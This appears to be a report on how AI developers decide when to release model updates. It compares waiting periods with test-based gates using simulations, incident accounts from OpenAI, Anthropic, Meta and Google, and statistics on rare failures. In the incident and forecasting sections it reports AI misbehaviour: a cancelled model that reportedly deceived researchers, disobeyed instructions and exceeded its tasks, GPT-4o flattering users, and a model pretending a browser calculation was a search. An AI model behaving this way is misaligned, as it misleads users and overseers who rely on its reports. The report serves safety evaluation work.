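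So far, Lonkar has tested EGE only in simulation. Each simulated developer considered ten candidates, each with an even chance of being harmful. In one test, the evaluator was so generous that harmful updates that were 0.10 worse looked 0.15 better. Without the correction for evaluator error, 2,997 of 3,000 developers accepted at least one harmful update. With the correction, none did, but the gate accepted only 53% to 76% of the good candidates when each sample had 5,000 cases. With 20,000 cases, it accepted all of them.

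A second simulation shows that a mathematical guarantee offers no protection when the samples are unrepresentative. Lonkar made the evaluator much less generous in the calibration sample than in the real test, so the correction was too small. All 3,000 simulated developers then accepted a harmful update, even though each sample contained 100,000 cases.

### A self-testing gate in use

Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, reports on a simpler gate in a working system, a marketing assistant that a company was developing for release. Whenever a developer merged new code, the gate put a bank of questions to the assistant and applied five thresholds:

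- at least 80% of tasks had to succeed;
- at least 90% of multi-turn research conversations had to keep their context;
- 95% of answers had to arrive within 15 seconds;
- at least 95% of safety tests had to pass;
- at least 80% of answers that needed sources had to cite them.

An update that met all five targets could proceed. If any score fell below 70% of its target, the gate marked the update for rollback. A person would decide the cases in between. Over four weeks and more than 20 internal releases, the gate ran 38 times, promoting 36 updates and marking two for rollback. The median run took just under seven minutes.

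Both rollbacks came in the first two runs. Every task succeeded by the gate's measure, but only half of the answers that needed sources cited any. Without the citation threshold, both updates would have passed, which is a good reason to test several things separately.

Maiorano's study gives only limited support for evidence gates. It followed one system for four weeks, before any customers used it, so live use could not show which faults the gate had missed. Maiorano notes that no promoted update led to a rollback in a later run, but the later runs used the same gate and could have missed the same faults.

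The gate's verdicts were also questionable. Two people rated 60 of the answers without seeing them. One agreed with the gate 67% of the time. The other agreed 63% of the time, which was no better than chance. Some disagreement was natural, because the gate rejected slow answers that read well. But when a separate AI model reviewed 40 answers the gate had accepted, it rejected nine for problems such as invented product features and replies that broke off early. EGE is meant to correct this sort of evaluator error.

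The bank of questions grew from 59 to 133 over the four weeks as the team added cases from staff use, hostile prompts and earlier failures. Adding cases this way is the usual answer to the complaint that a test catches only what somebody thought to measure. It protects well against known faults recurring, but less well against new ones.

### Replacing the calendar at Meta and OpenAI

Meta has used evidence to relax the code freeze, a much blunter calendar rule than a soak period, under which engineers may not make non-critical changes to software. Some Meta teams used to freeze large parts of their code at sensitive times such as the holiday shopping season, when an outage would be especially damaging. Later, managers had experts list the most important files, and engineers who wanted to change those files had to justify the change or were refused.

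*Leveraging Risk Models to Improve Productivity for Effective Code Un-Freeze at Scale* (Mockus, Abreu and colleagues, 2025) describes a statistical model that estimates how likely each code change is to cause an outage. The most useful predictors include whether the changed files have caused outages before, how many files the change touches and how many people reviewed it. On past data, the experts' lists flagged 27.3% of changes and caught 38% of those that caused outages. The model caught 60.8% when it flagged the same number of changes.

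In the winter 2023 freeze, Meta held back only 16% of changes for further justification. Engineers made 42% more changes than in the previous year's freeze, and outages fell by 52%. This is a comparison of two winters, not an experiment, so other improvements at Meta may explain part of the fall. Still, it suggests that a company can limit outages without stopping nearly all changes.

Meta has since started using language models to score changes. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk Using LLMs in Release Deployment* (Abreu, 2024) reports that the best language model caught 1.52 times as many outage-causing changes as the statistical model when each flagged 10% of changes. According to Meta (2025), the newer score let engineers make more than 10,000 changes during a major partner event in 2024 that a freeze would have blocked, with minimal effect on the live service.

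An AI developer could not simply copy this. Meta trained its scoring models on records of which change triggered each outage, and it makes far more code changes than any company makes new AI models. A similar score might work for frequent small updates, such as edits to prompts and settings, if the developer kept equally good records. The score is also only a prediction, and it failed to flag nearly four in ten of the outage-causing changes in the historical test, so Meta still needs its ordinary tests and canaries.

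Evidence can also stop a release that a fixed waiting period would eventually have allowed. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had been due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, told the Wall Street Journal that the model fell short of the company's standards, according to *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (The News International, 2026). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) describes internal tests in which the model reportedly failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks.

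If OpenAI's only rule had been a 30-day wait, it could have released the same model on day 31. The decision is also some evidence against the argument that launch dates lead staff to explain away bad results. OpenAI gave up a planned launch even though it had been releasing models quickly, with GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two more the week before. One case cannot show how reliably a company will do this, particularly when the company sets its own standard.

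### Fixing the thresholds in advance

A developer eager to release an update can pick easy test cases, a generous tolerance or a metric on which the update is sure to do well. Westover's concern about auditors who have to use their judgement under pressure applies here too. Supporters of evidence gates reply that the developer should set the tests and thresholds before anyone sees the results. The developer can keep a pass mark in the same settings file as a timer, where it is just as hard to loosen quietly.

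EGE goes further. Whoever or whatever produces the update has no control over the final test, and a log records who has seen the results. If the developer uses those results to improve the candidate, the improved version must be tested on new cases. The developer must also classify the risk of a change before testing it, so that nobody can reclassify an update as low-risk after disappointing results.

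How a gate handles thin evidence matters just as much. Some gates block an update only if a test finds a significant regression. A developer can improve its chances at such a gate by testing less, because a small test will miss most regressions. EGE reverses this incentive by requiring the developer to rule out a material loss. Its sampling margin is √(2 ln(1/e) ÷ n), where n is the number of cases and e is the accepted chance of error. With 100 cases and e at 5%, the margin is 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if the two versions scored the same, the developer could not rule out a loss of that size, so the old version would stay at any reasonable tolerance. With 10,000 cases, the margin falls to 0.024.

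A threshold fixed in advance can still be too low. Maiorano set the pass mark for task success at 80% when the assistant had achieved 92–95% before the study, so an update could have lost 12 points and still passed. Comparing each update with an earlier version, as Microsoft and EGE do, would reveal a drop of that size if the tolerance is tight. Lonkar's main simulation used a tolerance of 0.20 for protected abilities, which would be very loose for a real product.

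A developer can also set a lenient waiting period, such as one hour, but this is easier to recognise than a lenient pass mark, because anyone can see that an hour is short, while judging that an 80% pass mark is low takes some knowledge of the product.

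## Updates that failed after release, and what would have caught them

Supporters of fixed waiting periods and supporters of test evidence often cite the same failures. Four incidents from 2025 and 2026 have enough public detail to estimate what each rule would have done. Three involved AI products. The fourth was a Google Cloud outage caused by ordinary software, but a similar fault hit Google's AI service eight months later.

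### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

The April 2025 update to GPT-4o combined several changes meant to help the model make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

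*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how the company chose the update. Engineers made many candidates and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety. OpenAI then tested these on some of its users, who preferred a version called HH internally and were more likely to return to it daily. Testers from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH felt off, finding that it prolonged conversations too much and praised users too extravagantly.

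Users complained as soon as OpenAI released HH, and the company began rolling it back four days later. OpenAI described the version it restored, GG, as more balanced. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. OpenAI did not want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding.

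GG is a difficult case for supporters of fixed waiting periods. OpenAI released it in late March, replaced it with HH about a month later, and still considered it good enough to bring back. But the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress, so it had no systematic way to learn how that month of use was affecting vulnerable people.

A longer trial of HH might have helped if OpenAI had measured something other than daily return visits. In its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Several more weeks could have shown whether users grew tired of the praise. However, HH was already doing well on daily return visits, the sort of measure a developer would normally use to find out.

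OpenAI could have tested for flattery. Anthropic had developed a test in 2022, and OpenAI was already working on its own. But testing only whether HH was more sycophantic than GG would have compared one flattering model with another. Lonkar's scheme avoids this problem by using a fixed reference version.

Afterwards, OpenAI promised to treat deception, unreliability and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is the judgement of its testers. Until then, it had used its evaluations of deception and hallucination mainly to track progress. It also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try some updates early, but it did not promise a minimum waiting period.

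### Anthropic's overlapping server faults

Three server bugs affected Claude in August and September 2025, while the models had not changed. Two have come up already: the routing error that sent requests to the wrong servers, and the misconfiguration that put stray Thai characters into English answers. The third involved a compiler, a program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip.

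When Claude writes, it calculates a probability for every next token and picks from the most likely ones. On one type of chip, Anthropic's software found these tokens with a fast approximate search. For certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a chip handles together), a compiler bug made this search return completely wrong results. A workaround that Anthropic had added in December 2024 for a related problem happened to hide the bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in late August 2025 because it believed it had fixed the underlying cause.

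| Bug | Introduced | Fixed or rolled back | Known extent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | From 4 September, reaching Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour |
| Stray characters | 25 August | 2 September | Some requests to Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| Compiler bug | 25–26 August | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 | Confirmed for Haiku 3.5, suspected for Opus 3 and Sonnet 4 |

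The percentages understate how many people the routing error affected. Once the system sent a user's request to the wrong server, it tended to send follow-ups there too. Anthropic reported that about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted.

Before releasing changes like these, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers make spot checks, and used canaries. None of this caught the bugs, and users were the ones who noticed that something was wrong. Anthropic says the bugs were missed because its evaluations were noisy and because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged answer can still pass. Its privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. On 12 September, more than a month after the first complaints, Anthropic announced that it had found the causes, according to *Model output quality*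 (2025), a notice on its status page.

A rough calculation shows why an ordinary benchmark would have missed the routing error. Suppose Claude normally passes 80% of a test's questions, but only 60% when a request goes to the wrong server. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall pass rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. Detecting a drop that small takes about a million questions in each group, by the formula Microsoft uses. If engineers instead sent the same questions to each group of servers separately, they would need fewer than 100 questions per group to detect the 20-point drop.

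In response, Anthropic developed evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones, added a test for out-of-place characters, and promised to run quality checks continuously on its live servers. The compiler bug was harder to diagnose because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next, and turning on debugging tools could change the result. But the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors, so engineers could have found the discrepancy by comparing its results on the two kinds of hardware.

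More waiting would have done little to expose the stray characters, which were there from the first day. A seven-day waiting period starting on 25 August would have ended the day before Anthropic rolled the change back. Waiting could have helped by keeping the changes apart. Two bugs arrived within about a day of each other while the routing error was already active, and the change that made the routing error much worse followed on 29 August. Complaints rose sharply that day, but Anthropic did not immediately connect them with what looked like a routine adjustment. If each change had run alone for a week, engineers would have had fewer possible causes to check, but that rule would be a burden for a company that adjusts its servers all the time.

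### Three changes to Claude Code

Between early March and mid-April 2026, Anthropic made three changes that caused problems in Claude Code. They affected different users at different times, so the complaints looked like a vague general decline. Anthropic published its explanation on 23 April.

On 4 March Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At the high setting, Claude sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In internal tests, medium effort had been slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks. Users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April the company restored the higher default.

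Anthropic's internal tests did show a loss of intelligence with Claude Code's new default, although InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* lists the change among the problems that internal testing failed to catch. Anthropic misjudged how much its users would mind, and more test questions would only have measured the same loss more precisely. A trial in which some users kept the old default could have revealed users' preference before everyone got the new one.

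The bug released on 26 March, which affected sessions left idle for more than an hour, got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated test, and use by Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic says two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed it even when they tested versions meant for the public. The company took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April.

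Some users regularly worked in these stale sessions, which Anthropic called a corner case. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the explanation, and estimated he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones. Testing the public build with a long break in the session could have found the bug in an afternoon. Better code review might have found it even sooner. Opus 4.7 spotted the bug when Anthropic later gave it the faulty code and the related code it needed for context, although its predecessor, Opus 4.6, did not.

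The last change was an instruction in the system prompt. Opus 4.7 tended to be wordy, so Anthropic told it to write no more than 25 words between tool calls and no more than 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. The company tested the instruction internally for several weeks, found no regressions in the evaluations it ran, and released it with the new model on 16 April. While investigating the complaints, engineers removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

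Of all the incidents, this one is the closest to a direct comparison of testing time with testing breadth. Several weeks of testing did not reveal the fault, but a wider set of evaluations did. However, Anthropic gives neither the number of questions nor the margin of error, and a company that runs many evaluations should expect a few to show a drop by chance. Chance is a less likely explanation here because the drop appeared in two models. InfoQ also reports a Reddit user's claim that instructions to be brief were still in the prompt after Anthropic said it had removed them.

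Outsiders used the records that Claude Code keeps on users' computers to find evidence that its performance had declined. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls and found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first to editing code first. InfoQ notes that the symptoms fit Anthropic's explanation, although Anthropic did not confirm every claim. A developer could track the same behaviour from the first day of a canary release.

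Anthropic responded by promising both more testing and waiting periods. For any change that might make Claude less intelligent, it wrote, "we'll add soak periods, a broader eval suite, and gradual rollouts". It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to keep testing the effect of individual lines. It did not say how long the soak periods would be or how large a drop in evaluation scores would block a release.

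### Google Cloud's dormant fault

Google Cloud uses a program called Service Control to check that each request to its services is authorised and within the customer's quota. On 29 May 2025 Google added a feature to this program and released it region by region. According to the company's incident report, reproduced in Pingoru's *Multiple GCP products are experiencing Service issues* (2025), the faulty part of the code could run only after a certain kind of policy change. No such change occurred during the rollout, so the fault did not show up in any region.

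At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time on 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the system. Google's databases copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control began crashing repeatedly in every region. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* reported that the outage also affected other companies' products, including Spotify and some Cloudflare services.

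Google's engineers were investigating within two minutes and knew the cause within ten. The feature had an emergency off switch, so they could disable the faulty code everywhere within 40 minutes. The largest regions took longer to recover, up to two hours and 40 minutes in one case, because the restarting programs overloaded a database.

*Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares code like this to a land mine that nobody steps on during the rollout. Two weeks of requests from Google's customers had not triggered the failure. *When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) points out that the failure depended on the data in the policy. More of the same traffic would therefore not have triggered it either, but a single test policy with blank fields would have.

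A slower rollout could have limited the damage even if nobody had found the fault first. If Google had waited three weeks after releasing the code in one region, only that region would have crashed on 12 June. This would have been luck, because the date of the policy change was unrelated to the date of the release. If the policy change had come a month later, the three-week wait would have made no difference.

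Google says in its report that a feature flag, a switch for turning new code on in a few places at a time, would have let it catch the problem in staging. Hochstein asks how the company can know this, given that the fault took two weeks to appear in live use. Turning the code on gradually reveals the fault only if somebody also supplies the kind of policy that breaks it. Google also promises to address the trigger more directly by spreading such data gradually, with enough time between steps to detect problems, which amounts to a soak period for data.

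The same pattern has since affected AI models. On 27 February 2026 Google changed the configuration of a safety filter that serves all its Gemini models. Certain requests then triggered code that disrupted the filter, and customers saw errors across every Gemini model on the service (Google Cloud, 2026). An automatic alert reached engineers after 17 minutes, and they restored the service in just under two hours. Google could find both of its faults quickly because requests failed outright. Anthropic took weeks to find the cause when its models' answers got worse but kept arriving.

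### What incident reports leave out

The public knows about these incidents because the faulty updates were released. When a gate stops a bad update, the developer usually fixes it without telling anyone. GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled before launch, is a rare exception. Faults that nobody noticed are also missing from the record.

These incidents can therefore show how faults escape, but not how often. Suppose one developer's gate stops 98 of 100 faulty updates, while another's stops two of four. Each developer would have two public failures, although the first has a far better gate. To compare the gates, an outsider would need to know how many updates each one blocked, how many of those were faulty, and how many faulty ones got through.

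Companies also choose which failures to explain and how fully. On 16 June 2026, around 10% of requests to Claude's Sonnet and Opus models failed for 37 minutes, and errors continued on Opus 4.8 for another 80 minutes. Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) records the times and error rates but gives no cause. OpenAI's long explanation of the GPT-4o update does not mention that the restored version was also sycophantic. Google published its report the day after its outage, and Hochstein doubts that anyone can learn very much about an incident so quickly. He also criticises explanations that list the precautions engineers failed to take, because such lists make the engineers look careless without showing why their decisions made sense at the time.

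Hindsight makes broader testing look better than it would have looked before the release. Once people know what went wrong, they can nearly always name a test that would have caught it, but the developer would have had to pick it from thousands of possible tests.

In the table, "more days" means a longer wait with the same users and checks. "More exposure" means more inputs of the same kind, and "broader tests" means measuring something new or testing under different conditions. The entries are judgements based on published accounts, since nobody has rerun these releases under other rules.

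| Fault | More days | More exposure | Broader tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Doubtful, as trial users liked it | Little help with the same ratings | Yes, a test for sycophancy |
| Claude routing error | Only if the wait lasted beyond 29 August | Only with an enormous sample | Yes, the same questions sent to each group of servers |
| Stray characters in Claude's answers | Little help, as the fault began on the first day | Yes, if someone checked the text | Yes, a scan for out-of-place characters |
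| Claude compiler bug | Little help | Possibly, with many batch sizes | Yes, a comparison with other hardware |
| Claude Code's lower effort | Only if outside users had it during the wait | Little help, as tests had already shown the loss | Yes, a trial of what users preferred |
| Claude Code's idle-session bug | Little help beyond the first day | Yes, if sessions on the public build included long breaks | Yes, one session with a long break |
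| Claude Code's brevity instruction | No sign of it after several weeks | Unlikely with the same evaluations | Yes, the broader set found a 3% drop |
| Google Cloud outage | Could have limited the damage, by luck | No, two weeks of live traffic missed it | Yes, one policy with blank fields |

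## How rare a failure testing can find

A large enough test would have included some of the stray characters in Claude's answers. The rarer the failure, the larger the test has to be to find it. When a test finds no failures, a short calculation gives the highest failure rate it could have missed.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each conversation with an updated model has the same small probability, p, of going wrong in a particular way, and that the conversations are independent. The chance that n conversations all go well is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a given p with 95% confidence, a developer needs enough conversations to bring that chance down to 5%:

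(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 ÷ n

After n conversations without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

If all 700,000 conversations in the earlier seven-day soak example are clean, the developer can rule out failure rates above about 1 in 233,000. If the small service's 70 conversations are all clean, its failure rate could still be as high as 4%. The table shows how long the large service, with 10 million conversations a day, would need to rule out other rates.

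| Failure rate to rule out | Clean conversations needed | Time at 1% of traffic | Time at full traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 43 minutes | 26 seconds |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 30 days | 7 hours |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 300 days | 3 days |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 82 years | 300 days |

A test of 10 million conversations has a 37% chance of missing a failure that occurs, on average, once in 10 million. If a test of n conversations finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. A single failure raises that bound to about 4.7/n, so the developer would need about 47 million conversations to rule out a rate above 1 in 10 million at the same confidence level.

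These figures assume that the developer notices every failure. If monitoring catches only a share d of them, the bound becomes 3/(d × n). If it catches half, the test must double to 60 million conversations, which would take 600 days at 1% of traffic or six days at full traffic.

Near-duplicate inputs also weaken a test. Suppose that the conversations come in groups of m similar ones, and that r is the correlation between outcomes within a group, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). A standard approximation for the number of independent conversations they are worth is:

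n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × r]

If 30 million conversations consist of groups of ten that always succeed or fail together, they provide only as much evidence as 3 million independent conversations, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises to 1 in 1 million. If the correlation within each group is 0.5, they provide as much evidence as about 5.5 million independent conversations.

Inputs that look almost identical to a person can still produce different results from a model. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested models on easy questions in sets of four close variants. Among the 12 best models, the correlation between failures within a set was 0.09 to 0.20, so 30 million such questions would provide as much information as 19 to 24 million independent ones. The correlation may differ for rarer failures, but the result suggests that rewording questions is a useful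 way to enlarge a test.

### Limits known from aircraft software

Engineers who build software for aircraft and other dangerous machines have faced this problem for decades. A common requirement for civil airliners is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) defends this extreme target because, even if a system met it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

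Testing cannot show that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that one copy of such a system, running continuously, would take about 1.14 million years on average to fail. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

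Engineers can also fix each bug as it appears and project the improvement forward. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure on each input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aviation target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because the most frequent faults tend to show up first, so engineers remove them early and are left with faults that seldom appear. After 40 failures in tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures. After 130 failures, it was 70 times the average. Data from some large systems showed that about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

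A fault that causes about one error in 5,000 years of running time may never affect a given customer, but if 5,000 copies of the software are running, it will cause about one error a year. A popular AI model also runs on many machines at once, so its users can encounter within days failures that a single tester would not see in a lifetime.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding class of software, but accepts that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

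Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly but can be tested quickly. If a system handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, about 1.3 years of testing would be enough for the same target. They set this case aside because aircraft controls handle ten or more inputs a second. The exception fits a chat model better, because a developer can replay many conversations at once on separate machines. However, they warn that checking an answer often takes longer than producing it, which is a serious problem for a developer with 30 million answers to read.

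### Counting the old version's record

Strictly, each update resets the count of clean conversations to zero, so a developer that updates its model every month would never complete a 300-day test. Littlewood and Strigini note that even a repair can introduce a new fault, and that the only way to gain confidence in the repair seems to be to run the software for a long time without a new fault appearing.

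The old version's record can count towards the new one if the developer has good reason to think the update is at least as reliable. Reliability researchers call this a claim of improvement. Suppose the old version has handled 30 million conversations without a certain failure, so the developer is 95% confident that its rate is below 1 in 10 million. Suppose also that the developer is 90% sure the update fails no more often. If the developer treats both figures as probabilities, there is at most a 15% chance that either belief is wrong. The developer can therefore be at least 85% confident that the update's rate is below 1 in 10 million before testing it.

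The 90% is hard to justify. Williams and colleagues measured 20 kinds of misbehaviour in live use of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.2 and its successor GPT-5.4. By their figures, 13 of the 20 became more common, although a few rose by only about 1%, so a claim that the new model was no worse in any respect would have been false.

A developer who made the weaker assumption that a given rate would at most triple would have been right more often, for 17 of the 20 rates. That assumption triples the bound, to about 1 in 3.3 million in the example. A claim of improvement is much easier to defend for a corrected label in one tool than for new weights. The old version's record also provides no evidence about kinds of misbehaviour that version could not show, such as misuse of a tool it did not have.

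### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

A test with no failures can still contain warning signs. A model might pass a single test by refusing a dangerous request, yet comply once if it answered the same request 10,000 times. Jones and colleagues propose measuring the probability that each query produces the unwanted behaviour, and using the highest probabilities in a small test to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment.

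They convert each query's probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, suggests that the highest scores should roughly follow a straight line:

ln(1/n) = a × score + b

Here, the score is the value that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues estimate a and b from the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

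For example, suppose that one test query in 100 has at least a 1 in 10⁶ chance of producing dangerous instructions, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 10⁴ chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under this formula it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. The riskiest query in 10,000 should have about a 0.2% chance, and the riskiest in 100,000 about a 1.7% chance. The developer would have reason to hold the update even though the model refused every test query.

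The main experiments used requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From tests of 100 to 1,000 queries, the method forecast how risky the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. Its forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten (a factor of about 50), compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. Still, 72% of the method's forecasts were within a factor of ten. It also erred on the side of caution more often, underestimating the risk 34% of the time, against 72% for the bell curve.

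The method was better at forecasting how many queries would exceed a given level of risk, where it was off by a factor of six or seven on average. The team also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer in deployments of up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts based on 1,000 test queries were off by a factor of about 20 on average. In a separate experiment, the method predicted how often different system prompts would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions, and was off by a factor of about 11 on average.

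These errors are too large for a precise pass mark, but a developer could use the forecasts to see which risks need more testing. The deployments were at most 1,000 times larger than the tests. Jones and colleagues expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but they have not checked this. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real users may change what they ask once a new model arrives. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because finding the probability of any harmful answer would have taken far more computing.

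### Estimating the risk of one query

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its single most likely answer to each request, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

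Producing 10,000 answers to every query is expensive. Angell and colleagues instead alter the model's internal activity to make harmful answers more common, sample from this unsafe version, and correct for the alteration. The technique is importance sampling, and the estimate for one query is:

risk ≈ (1/k) × Σ [P(answer) ÷ Q(answer)] × h(answer)

Here k is the number of answers, P is the probability that the original model would give an answer, and Q is the probability that the unsafe version would. The value of h is 1 if a judging model labels the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose the unsafe version gives 100 harmful answers in 1,000, and each is a thousand times less likely from the original model. Each then counts as a thousandth of a harmful answer, so together they count as 0.1, and the estimated risk is 0.1 ÷ 1,000, or 1 in 10,000.

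The method's estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary answers but required 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy and invented facts, and it helped most where the behaviour was rarest. The comparison is less certain for the rarest failures, because 10,000 ordinary answers contain few or none of them.

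Rewording a request could greatly change the chance of a harmful answer. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each of 309 of the requests. In one case, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. A developer who tests only one wording of a dangerous question can miss nearly all of the risk.

Angell and colleagues forecast the risk across new queries from F, the share of test queries whose risk is no higher than a given level. The chance that at least one of n new queries exceeds that level is 1 − Fⁿ. If one query in 10,000 exceeds it, 30,000 queries have a 95% chance of including at least one that does, which is the rule of three again. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the paraphrases and reliably forecast the risk in the remaining 70%.

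The method needs access to the model's weights, which a developer has but most outside testers do not. So far, Angell and colleagues have tried it only on small models that answer a single message without a separate reasoning stage. It also relies on a judging model to recognise harm. A developer could use it to compare an update with the old version on a few hundred dangerous questions on which ordinary testing would show no failures from either.

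### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

Most users ask ordinary questions, so a developer also needs to know how often an update will misbehave when answering them. OpenAI published an account of its replay method, Deployment Simulation, in June 2026, and Williams and colleagues followed with a longer paper in July. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, dating from August 2025 to March 2026.

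The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including hateful content, invented facts and lying about the results of a tool. For each kind, a grading model counted the cases in the candidate's new answers. The team used that count as its forecast, then checked the forecast after release by running the same grader on live conversations.

OpenAI publicly registered its forecasts for GPT-5.4, but some of the final versions date from after the launch. It filed the first set on 6 March 2026. After releasing the model, the team made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the live results. The team made its forecasts for the earlier models in hindsight.

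A typical error, a factor of 1.5, would turn a true rate of 10 in 100,000 into a forecast of about 7 or 15. The announcement put the worst errors at roughly ten times larger. The factor-of-21 error mentioned earlier was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the live rate was 35.2. If OpenAI had set a limit of 5 per 100,000, GPT-5.4 would have passed in the simulation, but its rate in use would have been about seven times the limit.

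Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a closer forecast, 11 per 100,000. The simulation did better than this assumption on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its overall score was no better. Its advantage was on behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it gave the better forecast for eight of 11.

The simulation also predicted changes better than OpenAI's usual safety test, a collection of real prompts that had caused trouble for earlier models. Across three releases, when a failure's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 92% of the cases that both methods covered, compared with 54% for the usual test. This is the strongest evidence for the method, because a developer deciding whether to release an update mostly needs to know what has become worse.

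Replay can also reveal misbehaviour that nobody was looking for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The team later found it by running an automatic search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations, so OpenAI could have known about it before release. But calculator hacking was unusually common in GPT-5.1, so finding it is only weak evidence that the search would find rare misbehaviour.

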